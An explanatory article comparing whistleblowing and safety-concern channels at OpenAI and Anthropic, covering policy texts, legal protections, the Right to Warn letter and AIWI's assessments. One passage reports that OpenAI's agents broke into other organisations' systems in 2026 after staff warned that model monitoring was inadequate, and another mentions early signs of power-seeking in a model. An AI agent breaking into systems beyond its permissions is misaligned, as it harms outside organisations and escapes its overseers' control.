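# Internal whistleblowing and safety-concern channels at AI companies: what exists, what is published and what outsiders can verify

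## What an internal safety-concern channel is

An internal safety-concern channel is a route inside an AI company for staff to report concerns about a model, a safety test, a safeguard or the company's own rules on risk. It can be just a compliance officer's email address, or it can include an anonymous hotline, deadlines for a reply and a board committee. The most relevant companies are the frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose models. All three have published a frontier safety framework, which is a set of rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and for limiting those models when safeguards are too weak. Anyone can read the rules, but the people who know whether a company followed them before a particular launch are mostly its own staff.

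Staff can also take a concern outside the company. External reporting means going to a regulator, the police, a legislator or another public authority. Public disclosure means going to the press, civil society or the public, and most laws protect it less than external reporting.

### One concern and where it can go

Suppose an engineer is testing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company's framework requires a full set of tests before launch, but a competitor releases a model, the company moves its launch to an earlier date, and the research lead stops the tests halfway. The early results look bad but are inconclusive. This case is invented. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes a similar one, in which an engineer sees early signs of power-seeking in a model and a research lead who wants to release it threatens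 to fire the engineer for speaking up.

The engineer's manager is the obvious person to tell first. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, tells staff that ordinary discussion is often the best place for safety concerns, because judging them takes a lot of context. That is reasonable, since someone who has never run such a test may not see why half of it is too little. But the manager may have stopped the test, or may report to the person who did.

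A compliance team, which handles breaches of law and company policy, is outside the research group and can keep a record of the concern, but it still works for the company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raised this objection to OpenAI's earlier policy, from 2024, which sent reports through the legal team, which would have to defend the company in a dispute. An anonymous line lets the engineer leave out her name, but if only six people knew that the test had stopped early, she may soon be identified anyway.

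The board of directors can overrule management if it learns of a safety concern. Schuett proposes an internal audit team, independent of senior management, that receives safety concerns and reports them directly to the board. This keeps sensitive details inside the company. He concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence such teams.

The engineer's remaining options are outside the company. A regulator may have powers that no compliance officer has, but it needs legal authority over the problem and staff who understand it. A journalist needs neither, and a news story can force a company to respond within days. But the engineer has the least legal protection when going to a journalist, and a detailed account of what the model can do might help someone misuse it.

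Some proposals set an order for using these routes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with outside evaluators who work inside a developer, suggests that evaluators first report to a designated senior safety employee, then take serious or unresolved findings to an independent oversight body and, in exceptional cases, to the government. The last step is hard to arrange while developers take part in such assessments voluntarily. Evaluators also need protection from both the developer and their own organisation.

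### The parts of a channel

A channel's subject scope is the range of concerns it accepts. A hotline for fraud and harassment may not cover a report that a safety test was cut short. But OpenAI lists failure to follow its Preparedness Framework, the company's frontier safety framework, among the concerns staff can raise.

Covered persons are those who may use the channel and to whom the company promises protection. Employees are the easy case, but someone with a concern might instead be a contractor or a former employee. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, points out that covering contractors may strengthen accountability but also costs more, since developers may need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements.

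Every channel also needs a recipient, and a second one in case the first is the subject of the complaint. People often confuse confidentiality, where the company knows who the reporter is and limits who else learns it, with anonymity, where the company does not know. Anonymous two-way reporting lets the company ask the reporter questions without learning her identity. This matters because a one-line tip about a shortened test is nearly useless without follow-up. OpenAI offers anonymous two-way reporting through its hotline, the Integrity Line, and states that it cannot use the line's metadata to identify anyone.

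Then somebody has to look into the matter. An investigator can collect documents and interview people to find out whether someone broke a rule. A reviewer can ask the narrower question of whether the right people made the decision with enough information. OpenAI investigates misconduct but reviews safety concerns, and it states that such a review is not a formal investigation. The difference matters a lot to the engineer, because a review could properly end with the finding that senior leaders knew about the shortened test and chose to launch anyway.

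A reporter needs feedback on what happened to her concern to decide sensibly whether to take it further. An appeal would let her ask someone else to look at it again. OpenAI promises to tell staff when a safety review has ended, but its policy has no appeal step and warns that some reporters will not be fully satisfied.

The last element is protection from retaliation, meaning harm to someone's job, pay or standing because they raised a concern. Companies usually promise it only for reports made in good faith, which means the reporter must reasonably believe the concern is true, even if it turns out to be wrong. Retaliation is easier to recognize when a company dismisses someone than when it isolates them or takes away their projects. OpenAI counts these subtler forms as retaliation but excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so whether a bad review two months after a report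 counts would depend on the manager's motive.

### Why AI is a hard case

Whistleblower law developed around employees who catch their employer breaking the law. The United States has no general federal statute protecting private-sector whistleblowers, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Separate statutes cover particular industries, such as railways and food, and state laws fill some of the gaps. The most important of these for AI has been section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which bars employers from punishing workers who report a violation of any law or regulation, whether to the government or inside the company.

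The engineer's difficulty is the word "violation", because a company that releases a model against its own safety policy may break no law, as Bommasani and colleagues observe. Bullock and Arnold (2025) give a more serious example in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. A routine test shows that a model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, releases the model, and misdescribes the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold think it is highly uncertain whether even this company broke the law. They compare the situation to file sharing, where courts were still deciding in 2005 which successors to Napster, founded in 1999, were lawful.

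Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that an activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety, and federal law similarly protects railway workers who report hazardous conditions. LawAI notes that protection under such laws depends on how serious and how likely the danger is, whatever the company's policy says. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, extends protection to some reports of catastrophic AI risk, while a federal bill was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

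A danger standard is still hard for the engineer to meet, because her research lead stopped the test that would have shown how dangerous the model is. She can much more easily prove the gap in the testing.

The other difficulty is that, as Bullock and Arnold argue, often only the people who helped build a model have the information to recognise its risks. As of mid-2025, the United States required few alternative checks, such as outside audits or safety tests before release. Some risks can also arise while a company is using a model internally, before customers see it. The evidence is also usually a trade secret. Federal law gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so the immunity does not cover disclosures about lawful risks.

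There are decent reasons to keep some of these limits. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could acquire a rival's secrets by hiring one well-placed employee, and publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. These risks support having good internal channels much more strongly than they support making those channels the only ones.

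### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Weeks earlier, journalists had reported that OpenAI was telling departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned).

Eleven signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, then at Google DeepMind and previously at Anthropic. The other six stayed anonymous, including all four who then worked at OpenAI. Three senior AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

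The signatories argued that confidentiality agreements left them free to complain only to the companies that might be failing to act, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies would neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and would not punish such criticism by holding back vested equity or other earned benefits.
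2. They would provide a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former staff could reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could also raise risks with the public as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against staff who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

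In the fourth demand, the signatories conceded that staff should try an anonymous process first once an adequate one existed. Until then, staff should remain free to go public. Whether staff should try the process before going public therefore depends on whether it is adequate, but the letter doesn't specify who would decide that.

Juliette Powell, who studies employee protest, told TechRepublic that employees' open letters achieve little without public support, and that large technology companies were very unlikely to agree to such terms and enforce them. She was partly wrong about the first demand. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for better reporting systems, records that OpenAI and Anthropic both removed non-disparagement clauses from their standard agreements.

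Google DeepMind was slower. In autumn 2026 some of its British staff found that their contracts barred them for life from criticising the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against leavers. Google also dropped the post-employment restriction for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged. British law already voids any term that would stop a legally protected disclosure, but one employee responded that an unenforceable clause can still intimidate people.

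### At-will employment and the worth of a promise

Most private employees in the United States work at will, which means their employer can dismiss them at any time, for any reason or none, unless a law or contract forbids it. California's Labor Code makes this the default for jobs without a fixed term. Transformer reported in December 2025 that most OpenAI staff work at will. Can the engineer sue her company for breaking its promise if it fires her after promising no retaliation?

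In New York, a promise in a company's code of conduct not to retaliate against employees who report violations may well be unenforceable. In *Lobosco v. NY Tel. Co./Nynex* (2001), the New York Court of Appeals considered the case of Anthony Lobosco, a product manager dismissed by the telephone company NYNEX in 1996. He claimed that the company was punishing him for refusing to testify untruthfully and for reporting a colleague who had hidden documents. NYNEX said it dismissed him for unreported contacts with the other side in a lawsuit. Its code of conduct promised "protection against any form of reprisal" for people who reported violations, but the company had printed on the facing page that the code was not a contract of employment and that it could dismiss staff at any time. The court held that an employee who relies on the promise must also accept the disclaimer, so Lobosco's contract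 claim failed. New York's whistleblower statute did not apply to his facts.

The law is more favorable to employees in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. The law firm Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) explains that juries there may infer a contract from personnel policies, long service and assurances of continued employment. A disclaimer in a handbook does not automatically defeat such a claim, though a signed agreement that employment is at will usually does.

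California courts also allow employees to sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co.* (1998), an inspector said his employer had fired him for objecting when it shipped aircraft parts that had failed inspection. The California Supreme Court let his claim proceed because federal air-safety regulations supplied the policy and were "tethered to" a statute. A developer's own safety framework cannot support such a claim unless a statute backs it.

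OpenAI's 2026 policy neither says that it binds the company as a contract nor includes a disclaimer like NYNEX's, so a court would have to decide whether the promise is enforceable. A lawyer advising the engineer would first look for a statute that protects her. Even if one applied, the engineer would have to show why the company dismissed her, which is difficult because employers seldom write down that they are retaliating.

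### Four things an outsider might want to know

Sometimes outsiders can learn only that a channel exists. In the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), some developers chose the answer "non-public policy exists". A reader can't tell from that answer whether a contractor could use the channel or who would read her report.

To know a channel's rules, a reader needs the full text of the policy that sets them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework 25% for speak-up culture because the framework mentions the Raising Concerns Policy but guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. The January 2026 policy itself offers an anonymous line and forbids retaliation, so the score is a fair reading of the framework but a poor guide to the channel.

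Reading a channel's policy cannot establish whether the channel works as written. Checking OpenAI's claim that it has no access to identifying metadata, for example, would take a technical inspection, a trial report or candid accounts from people who have used the line.

Last, an outsider might ask what came of the reports. Companies could publish how many they received and how they resolved them, which AIWI calls Level 2 transparency. Counts alone would be hard to interpret, since a year with no reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that employees were afraid to report. In the engineer's case, the useful fact would be whether anyone finished the test before launch.

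## OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

The Raising Concerns Policy is OpenAI's written procedure for staff who want to report wrongdoing or a worry about AI safety. OpenAI (2024) published a three-page first version that October, a few months after the reports about its exit agreements. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), no frontier AI company had made its whistleblowing policy public before. OpenAI (2026) replaced the first version with a 13-page one dated 12 January 2026. In the post that accompanied the revision, OpenAI (2026) dates the Integrity Line, its hotline for anonymous reports, to April 2024.

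OpenAI does not appear to have revised the policy since January. The Diario TI article *OpenAI despide a tres empleados y alega manejo indebido de información sensible*, published on 5 October 2026, still cites the January version as current. The contents page lists a revision history, but the published copy doesn't include it, so anyone who wants to know what changed has to compare the two versions. The version also matters when reading older ratings, because OpenAI gave the October 2024 text as its answer when the Future of Life Institute surveyed developers in 2025.

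### What changed between the two versions

About a third of the new document is an appendix of terms for particular countries, with the longest set for the European Union. The biggest change in the main text is that OpenAI has put its Compliance team in charge of the process. In 2024, staff could go to their manager, HR, the Integrity Line or the legal team, which also answered questions about the policy. Compliance now manages the Integrity Line, tracks each concern and tells the person who raised it about the outcome "to the extent appropriate".

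This partly answers the objection that reports went to the lawyers who would defend the company in a dispute. But lawyers are still involved, since staff can report misconduct to Legal, and Security Legal is one of the teams that may lead an investigation.

The new version also gives safety complaints about launches a better first reviewer, Compliance. OpenAI used to treat concerns about its "research and product roadmap or launches" as disagreements with business decisions and refer them to the teams responsible for the subject, so a complaint that a launch was rushed could go to the people who were rushing it.

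The 2024 version of the policy offered feedback only case by case, and only to people who gave their names. OpenAI now promises to tell people who report misconduct when it has resolved the matter, and people who raise safety concerns when it has finished its review.

OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it did not prohibit staff from reporting to government agencies. It now writes that they are free to do so without telling the company first, and that it will protect them from retaliation if they act in good faith. It has also added Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline, which takes reports under SB 53, to its list of outside authorities. The list does not include journalists or outside research groups, and OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct.

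Some of the 2024 text was better for people reporting concerns. It prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report. The 2026 version has no such sentence. OpenAI now promises to respect a request for anonymity and claims that it has no access to the line's metadata. A technical barrier is welcome, but it doesn't stop a manager from asking around about who could have known. The rule against retaliation might apply, but only if the manager acted against the person who reported or was trying to discourage people from speaking up.

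OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it followed a process for sending certain categories of concern directly to the board's Audit Committee. It now writes that it "may" notify the committee, depending on how serious the allegations are. The older process may still exist, but the policy no longer describes it.

One deletion that does help reporters is OpenAI's former request that they not conduct their own review or investigation. That request did not suit people whose job is to test models, since a researcher can hardly report a gap in the evidence without looking into it. Researchers still have to be careful how they investigate, because OpenAI's list of misconduct includes bypassing access controls and, unless the law protects it, taking internal documents outside its systems.

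### Misconduct and AI Safety Concerns

OpenAI defines Misconduct as conduct that violates a law, a regulation or company policy, or that creates a health and safety risk in the workplace. Its examples include getting around accounting procedures, paying bribes, bullying a colleague and leaking to the media. One example is specific to AI and covers breaking a law or regulation on its safe development, testing or use, as well as "intentional violations" of OpenAI's own policies on those subjects.

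The word "intentional" is new; the 2024 list covered any violation of a company policy on AI safety. OpenAI's general definition of Misconduct also names intentional violations of AI policies. That definition first covers any conduct that violates company policy, so an accidental breach may still count, but most readers would conclude that it belongs in the other category.

An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's products, models or services could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. OpenAI gives these examples:

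- noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework
- model outputs that could hurt people because they are wrong, slanted or dangerous
- features that people could use to commit fraud, spread misinformation or invade someone's privacy
- gaps in alignment work, in launch processes or in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
- insufficient mitigations for known risks
- new risks from new capabilities
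- weak data governance, monitoring or rollout procedures

The policy covers a broad range of concerns, including those that involve no rule-breaking or catastrophic harm. An engineer whose company has lawfully released a dangerous model could use this channel, even though many whistleblower statutes would not help her.

OpenAI sets different thresholds for reporting misconduct and safety concerns. It tells staff to report possible misconduct even if they are unsure whether it qualifies. For safety concerns, it asks them to come forward when discussion and collaboration are not dealing with the problem, though it also says they can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time.

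The definition of good faith differs in the same way. Someone reporting misconduct must reasonably believe that it may have occurred. Someone reporting a safety concern must reasonably believe that it "needs to be further addressed", which is harder to defend once senior people have considered the matter and decided to take no further action. OpenAI also asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether their colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. It tells them that if so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

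That is fair advice for most disagreements, but it depends on ordinary discussions working. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, describes a case where they apparently didn't. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, two employees e-mailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives ignored them, according to the article, which draws on messages seen by The New York Times. OpenAI's own list of safety concerns includes weak monitoring, so the same complaint would have qualified for the formal channel.

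### How OpenAI handles a misconduct report

OpenAI sets out seven steps for a misconduct report:

1. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to a team. If there is a credible allegation that someone broke the law or company policy, the lead usually goes to Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a vague report.
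3. The investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved.
4. The investigator or another appropriate team tries to determine whether anyone broke the law or company policy.
5. The investigator discusses the findings with HR or others who need to know, then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline.
6. OpenAI tells the reporter when it has resolved the issue. Unless there are extenuating circumstances, it gives her an update no later than 30 days after the initial report.
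7. For certain kinds of concern, OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes, to ask whether she needs support or has suffered retaliation.

The 30-day limit applies to an update. An investigation can take longer, and OpenAI doesn't commit to further updates at set intervals.

The fifth step is the weakest point for a report about someone senior. After establishing the facts, the investigator must agree on the outcome with a manager, and OpenAI doesn't specify who that manager is when the report concerns an executive. The conflict check in the second step applies when the case is assigned, before the outcome is decided.

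The follow-up in the seventh step would be valuable because retaliation often begins after an investigation has ended. OpenAI says it may follow up in cases such as retaliation, discrimination, harassment and hostile workplaces. The list isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't mention violations of AI safety policy. An engineer who has reported her research lead for skipping a test has as much reason to want a follow-up as someone who has reported any of the listed problems.

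OpenAI asks its extended workforce of contractors to report concerns to their own employers first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency.

### How OpenAI reviews a safety concern

The safety track is shorter. Compliance reviews the report with "relevant subject matter experts" and tries to establish whether the right people are making, or made, the decision with enough information. If it concludes that the reporter is objecting to a business or policy decision that involved the appropriate people, the matter can end there. Otherwise, Compliance may escalate the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

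The Safety Advisory Group brings together staff from different parts of the company to evaluate risks and safeguards. It makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, according to a February 2025 update on voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). The Safety and Security Committee oversees major releases and has the authority to delay one until the company has resolved safety concerns. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, places the committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee is the only recipient named in the safety track that is outside management and has a stated power to delay a launch.

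Arguably, compliance officers should ask only who made a launch decision and what they knew. Compliance officers cannot judge whether a model is dangerous, and experts who have seen all the evidence still disagree. If every hotline report reopened a launch decision, any of several thousand employees could stall a release. Checking the process at least catches cases where bad news never reached the people in charge.

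But well-informed leaders can still make a bad decision, so a reporter's best argument will usually be that the decision makers lacked "sufficient information". If she can show that they didn't have a test result they should have had, Compliance has a clear reason to escalate.

AIWI notes that OpenAI doesn't make clear whether the experts in a safety review come from inside or outside the company. For a concern about the Preparedness Framework, the obvious people to ask would be the Preparedness team, which assesses severe risks from OpenAI's models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Either way, few people at the company will know a particular test well, and some of them may have worked on it. The policy has a conflict-of-interest check for misconduct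 reports but none for safety-review experts.

OpenAI sets no deadline for any part of the safety track. It says only that Compliance helps to ensure "timely consideration".

### One skipped test, reported in two ways

Suppose the engineer from the earlier example works at OpenAI, and the launch is nine days away. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 version, the company commits to running a set of automated tests on every covered model before deployment. Staff then compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The engineer's research lead stopped the biological tests halfway. (OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so these details may change.)

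She first reports an intentional policy violation, writing that her research lead knew the tests were mandatory and stopped them to save time. Her allegation fits the definition of Misconduct because OpenAI calls the framework "this policy". She should receive an acknowledgement within two business days. An investigator can then read the lead's messages and interview him and the launch team.

The lead may reply that he thought the framework did not apply because the model was a minor update. The framework excludes many minor updates, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. He broke no rule if the group had ruled the model exempt, but OpenAI can discipline him if it hadn't and his messages show he knew the tests were required. The engineer should get her update by day 30, three weeks after the launch.

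Suppose she reports an inadequate safeguard instead. She leaves out the lead's motives and writes that OpenAI is about to release a model without enough evidence that its protections against biological misuse will work. Her report is an AI Safety Concern, and Compliance asks the experts whether the right people are deciding with enough information.

If the Capabilities Report presented the half-finished tests as complete, the answer should be no. Compliance can then take the matter to the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee, which could delay the launch. If the report disclosed the gap and the group accepted it, Compliance may decide that the right people were involved and close the review. OpenAI has promised to tell her when the review ends, but that could also be after the launch.

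| | Intentional policy violation | Inadequate safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did someone break the law or company policy? | Are the right people deciding with sufficient information? |
| First reply | OpenAI aims for 2 business days | No deadline |
| Conflict check | Before assignment | None stated |
| Evidence | Documents and interviews | Review with subject experts |
| Update | Within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | When the review ends |
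| Possible recipients | A manager, HR, the Audit Committee | Senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee |
| Possible result | Discipline, changes to policies or processes | Escalation, or no change |

If her report is classified as misconduct, it gets deadlines and an investigator, but the investigation is about what her research lead did. If it is classified as a safety concern, it can reach the people who could stop the launch, but there is no guarantee it will reach them in time. The policy doesn't prevent her from making both claims in one report, and with nine days left she would probably be wise to do so. OpenAI doesn't explain who decides a report's category or what happens to a report that belongs in both.

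She may not know why the lead stopped the tests. Her most accurate report would then be only that OpenAI had skipped a test its framework requires. Noncompliance with the framework is on the list of safety concerns, so a report worded this way would probably lead to a review. Yet in the framework, OpenAI promises to "track and appropriately investigate" any reported noncompliance, and to take corrective action if the report proves correct. OpenAI could argue that a Compliance review is an appropriate investigation, but that is hard to reconcile with its statement that the review is not a formal investigation.

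The 2024 policy was no clearer on this point. OpenAI listed violations of its AI safety policies among the concerns staff could raise, but said its investigators handled violations of law, regulation or the Employee Handbook. It sent complaints about launches to the responsible teams. A report of a skipped test could have gone to the investigators or to one of those teams.

The engineer does have one useful option under the framework, which lets employees ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. If the summary describes the biological tests as complete, she has good evidence that someone misinformed the group. But biological test results are among the most likely to be too sensitive to share.

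A separate procedure could apply if the model caused harm after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "employee escalation" as one way the company may learn of a potential AI safety incident, after which response teams investigate its cause and impact. That passage does not mention the Raising Concerns Policy, so it is unclear whether a report to Compliance would start this process.

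### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's assessment

AIWI evaluated the 2024 policy against Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems and the European Union's whistleblower directive, with help from scholars, lawyers and whistleblower support groups. In a preliminary assessment published on 27 January 2026, it found that the new version significantly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical.

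The critical improvements were the central role for Compliance, the separate category for AI safety, and the commitments on communication. AIWI says the first two partly answer its criticism. It credits OpenAI more fully for the third, citing acknowledgement within 2 business days, updates within 30 days, and follow-up checks 30 to 45 days after retaliation, discrimination and harassment cases close.

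Those numbers match the policy, but AIWI doesn't mention that OpenAI gives them only for reports of misconduct. An employee who relied on the assessment might expect a reply within two days to a report about a dangerous model, but OpenAI has not promised one. AIWI also makes the commitments sound firmer than they are, since OpenAI only "aims" to meet the first deadline and "may" carry out the last check. OpenAI does promise to handle "every report" in a timely way, which could include safety concerns, but it sets no deadline. The third improvement is therefore much smaller for safety concerns than AIWI's account suggests.

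AIWI's list of remaining gaps is better supported. AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives. It also found no appeal process and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for a reporter who disagrees with the outcome. In the engineer's case, Compliance could close the review without the committee learning of it.

OpenAI's promise against retaliation may be hard to enforce, partly for the same reason that Lobosco's contract claim failed in New York. AIWI points out that OpenAI neither makes the promise legally binding nor warns staff that it may be voluntary. AIWI also raises the problem of attorney-client privilege, the rule that lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. OpenAI doesn't promise not to claim privilege over discussions of a report, so an employee who sued for retaliation might be unable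 to obtain the records that would show why the company dismissed her.

AIWI also found no performance indicators for the channel and no commitment to report on its use to the board, staff or the public. SB 53 requires some of what is missing, such as monthly updates to the person who reported a concern. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do these things in practice, but it worries that employees have to guess. Some will then stay silent when they would have been protected, and others will speak up expecting protection they don't have.

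For these reasons AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that the whistleblower had reported internally in more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases brought under federal whistleblower laws. That figure is weaker evidence of the danger of reporting internally than it looks. If most whistleblowers report internally first, internal reporters would make up most retaliation cases even if reporting internally were no riskier than going outside.

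AIWI discloses that it shared its findings on the 2024 policy with OpenAI's leadership and then discussed them with the company. OpenAI told AIWI that it had started revising the policy before the findings arrived, so outsiders can't tell how much AIWI influenced the new version. AIWI also has some reason to see progress, because it is grading OpenAI on how far it followed AIWI's own advice.

AIWI is also critical of OpenAI, however. In an October 2026 commentary for Fortune, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, its co-leader Karl Koch and two co-authors wrote that OpenAI's "actions keep contradicting its words" (Koch, 2026). Readers who suspect bias for or against OpenAI can check most of the January assessment against the policy itself.

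### Promises that outsiders cannot test

OpenAI's claim that it has "no way" to obtain the metadata is the most specific of its promises and one of the hardest to check. The Integrity Line's web address is outside OpenAI's domain, which suggests that another company hosts it. This makes the claim more plausible, because the host could keep the metadata and withhold it from OpenAI. But whether the claim is true depends on the system's settings and on OpenAI's contract with the host, and outsiders have seen neither.

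The claim also covers only the hotline. An employee using a company laptop may leave a trace in the browser history or network logs just by opening the page. One of the links in the policy appears to run through an internal OpenAI shortcut. Using a personal device on another network would avoid most of these traces, but OpenAI doesn't advise this in the policy.

Someone who reports a concern can tell whether OpenAI kept its promises to acknowledge the report within two days and send an update within 30. Other people will know only if she tells them. She can't easily check whether OpenAI looked for conflicts of interest before it chose an investigator, or whether it shared her name only with the few people who needed it.

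The promise not to retaliate is even harder to verify. OpenAI said on 9 October 2026 that it has never dismissed an employee for raising concerns (quoted in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The three researchers dispute its reasons for dismissing them. To test OpenAI's claim, an outsider would need to know who had raised concerns, what happened to their jobs afterwards and why. Much of that information is confidential, partly to protect the people who raised concerns.

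OpenAI could more easily disclose how many safety concerns Compliance has escalated to the Safety and Security Committee, since a total covering several years would be unlikely to identify anyone. Neither version of the policy commits the company to publishing that number.

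## Anthropic's policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's staff can report, anonymously if they wish, that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary frontier safety framework. The reporting rules are in a separate document, the *RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy*. Its first published version is dated 4 December 2025. The company released a second version to staff in February 2026 and published it on 24 March, according to its RSP update log (Anthropic, 2026).

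The policy covers far fewer concerns than OpenAI's, but since February Anthropic has promised to investigate every report that falls under it.

### The line before the policy was public

The reporting line existed more than a year before Anthropic published the policy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), in July 2024 Anthropic publicly rejected non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. While explaining that position on a public forum, one of the company's co-founders mentioned that any employee could also report RSP breaches through an anonymous line.

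One forum reader asked who handled the complaints, what they could be about, and what would happen if only a few people could have written a particular report. An Anthropic employee responded by going through the process up to the point of typing a report. An internal link led to a two-page policy, which linked to a reporting site run by another company. A reporter could describe the problem there, attach documents and receive a random password to log back in and exchange messages. People could also use the site from a personal device or after leaving Anthropic.

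Reports went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive who oversees the RSP. Sam McCandlish held that role at the time. Anyone who didn't trust him with a report could go to the board of directors, where Daniela Amodei handled such reports. The employee thought Anthropic could do little about reports that only one person could have written, beyond promising not to retaliate.

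Another reader soon pointed out that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, so a concern about him had no obvious recipient. The employee trusted her to handle such a concern fairly but agreed that the arrangement might be uncomfortable, and offered to suggest adding another board member.

### The argument over publishing it

One forum user was glad the line existed but couldn't see why Anthropic kept the policy private, unless people would find it weak. The employee replied that publishing the policy mattered much less than whether the company upheld it and expected staff to use it. The employee said Anthropic did both, and mentioned not being bound by a non-disparagement agreement. The employee added that reviewing the policy for publication would take time, and that critics might seize on a misreading. The user mostly withdrew the suggestion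 that keeping the policy private was a sign it was weak, and proposed that an outside auditor read it and publish an opinion.

As the employee said, a published policy can't show whether the company follows it. The employee's own account is better evidence of that, but the employee had never needed the line and was confident that Anthropic would welcome even grave concerns.

But the same discussion shows why publication is useful, because a reader needed only the names of the two recipients to find a weakness in the design. A written policy also gives staff something to hold the company to, and lets outsiders see when the company changes its promises. Reviewing two pages can't have taken much work. The worry about misreading is more reasonable. Having an auditor read the policy privately would have dealt with it, but the public would have had to trust the auditor.

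The suggestion about another board member had no visible effect on the first published version. In December 2025, reports about the RSO still went to the president.

### Publication in December 2025

By August 2025, Anthropic had outlined its channels on its Transparency Hub website. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) noted that the company had no public whistleblower policy but planned to share more soon. Anthropic had given the institute further details in a survey, including who was covered and how the company protected confidentiality. The policy appeared in December, and the journalist James Ball was the first to report it, in Transformer.

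*Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (18 December 2025), by AIWI, the campaign group that later assessed OpenAI's revision, praises Anthropic as the second major AI company to publish such a policy and the first to do so without pressure from regulators or a scandal. The claim about pressure is generous, since AIWI had itself been campaigning for publication since July, with more than 35 signatories. California had also passed SB 53 in September, and Anthropic published its framework for complying with that law in the same month as the reporting policy. The EU's code of practice for AI models gives publishing a whistleblower policy as an example of a healthy risk culture. It is only an example, so Anthropic still deserves some credit.

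AIWI was more interested in Anthropic's promise to "measure and verify compliance to this policy" through monitoring and through internal and external reviews. It knew of no other frontier developer that had publicly committed to this. Anthropic didn't say what it would measure or whether it would publish the results.

AIWI left three matters to clarify before a fuller evaluation, including how the policy fitted with Anthropic's other, unpublished policies on misconduct and who could use the channel. Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, but it also seemed to cover research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models. It was unclear whether the wider workforce could use the channel.

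Anthropic stated that it considers internal reports of RSP breaches legally protected from retaliation, but AIWI couldn't tell which law Anthropic meant. If no statute covers such reports, the statement might still help a California employee argue that Anthropic had made her a binding promise.

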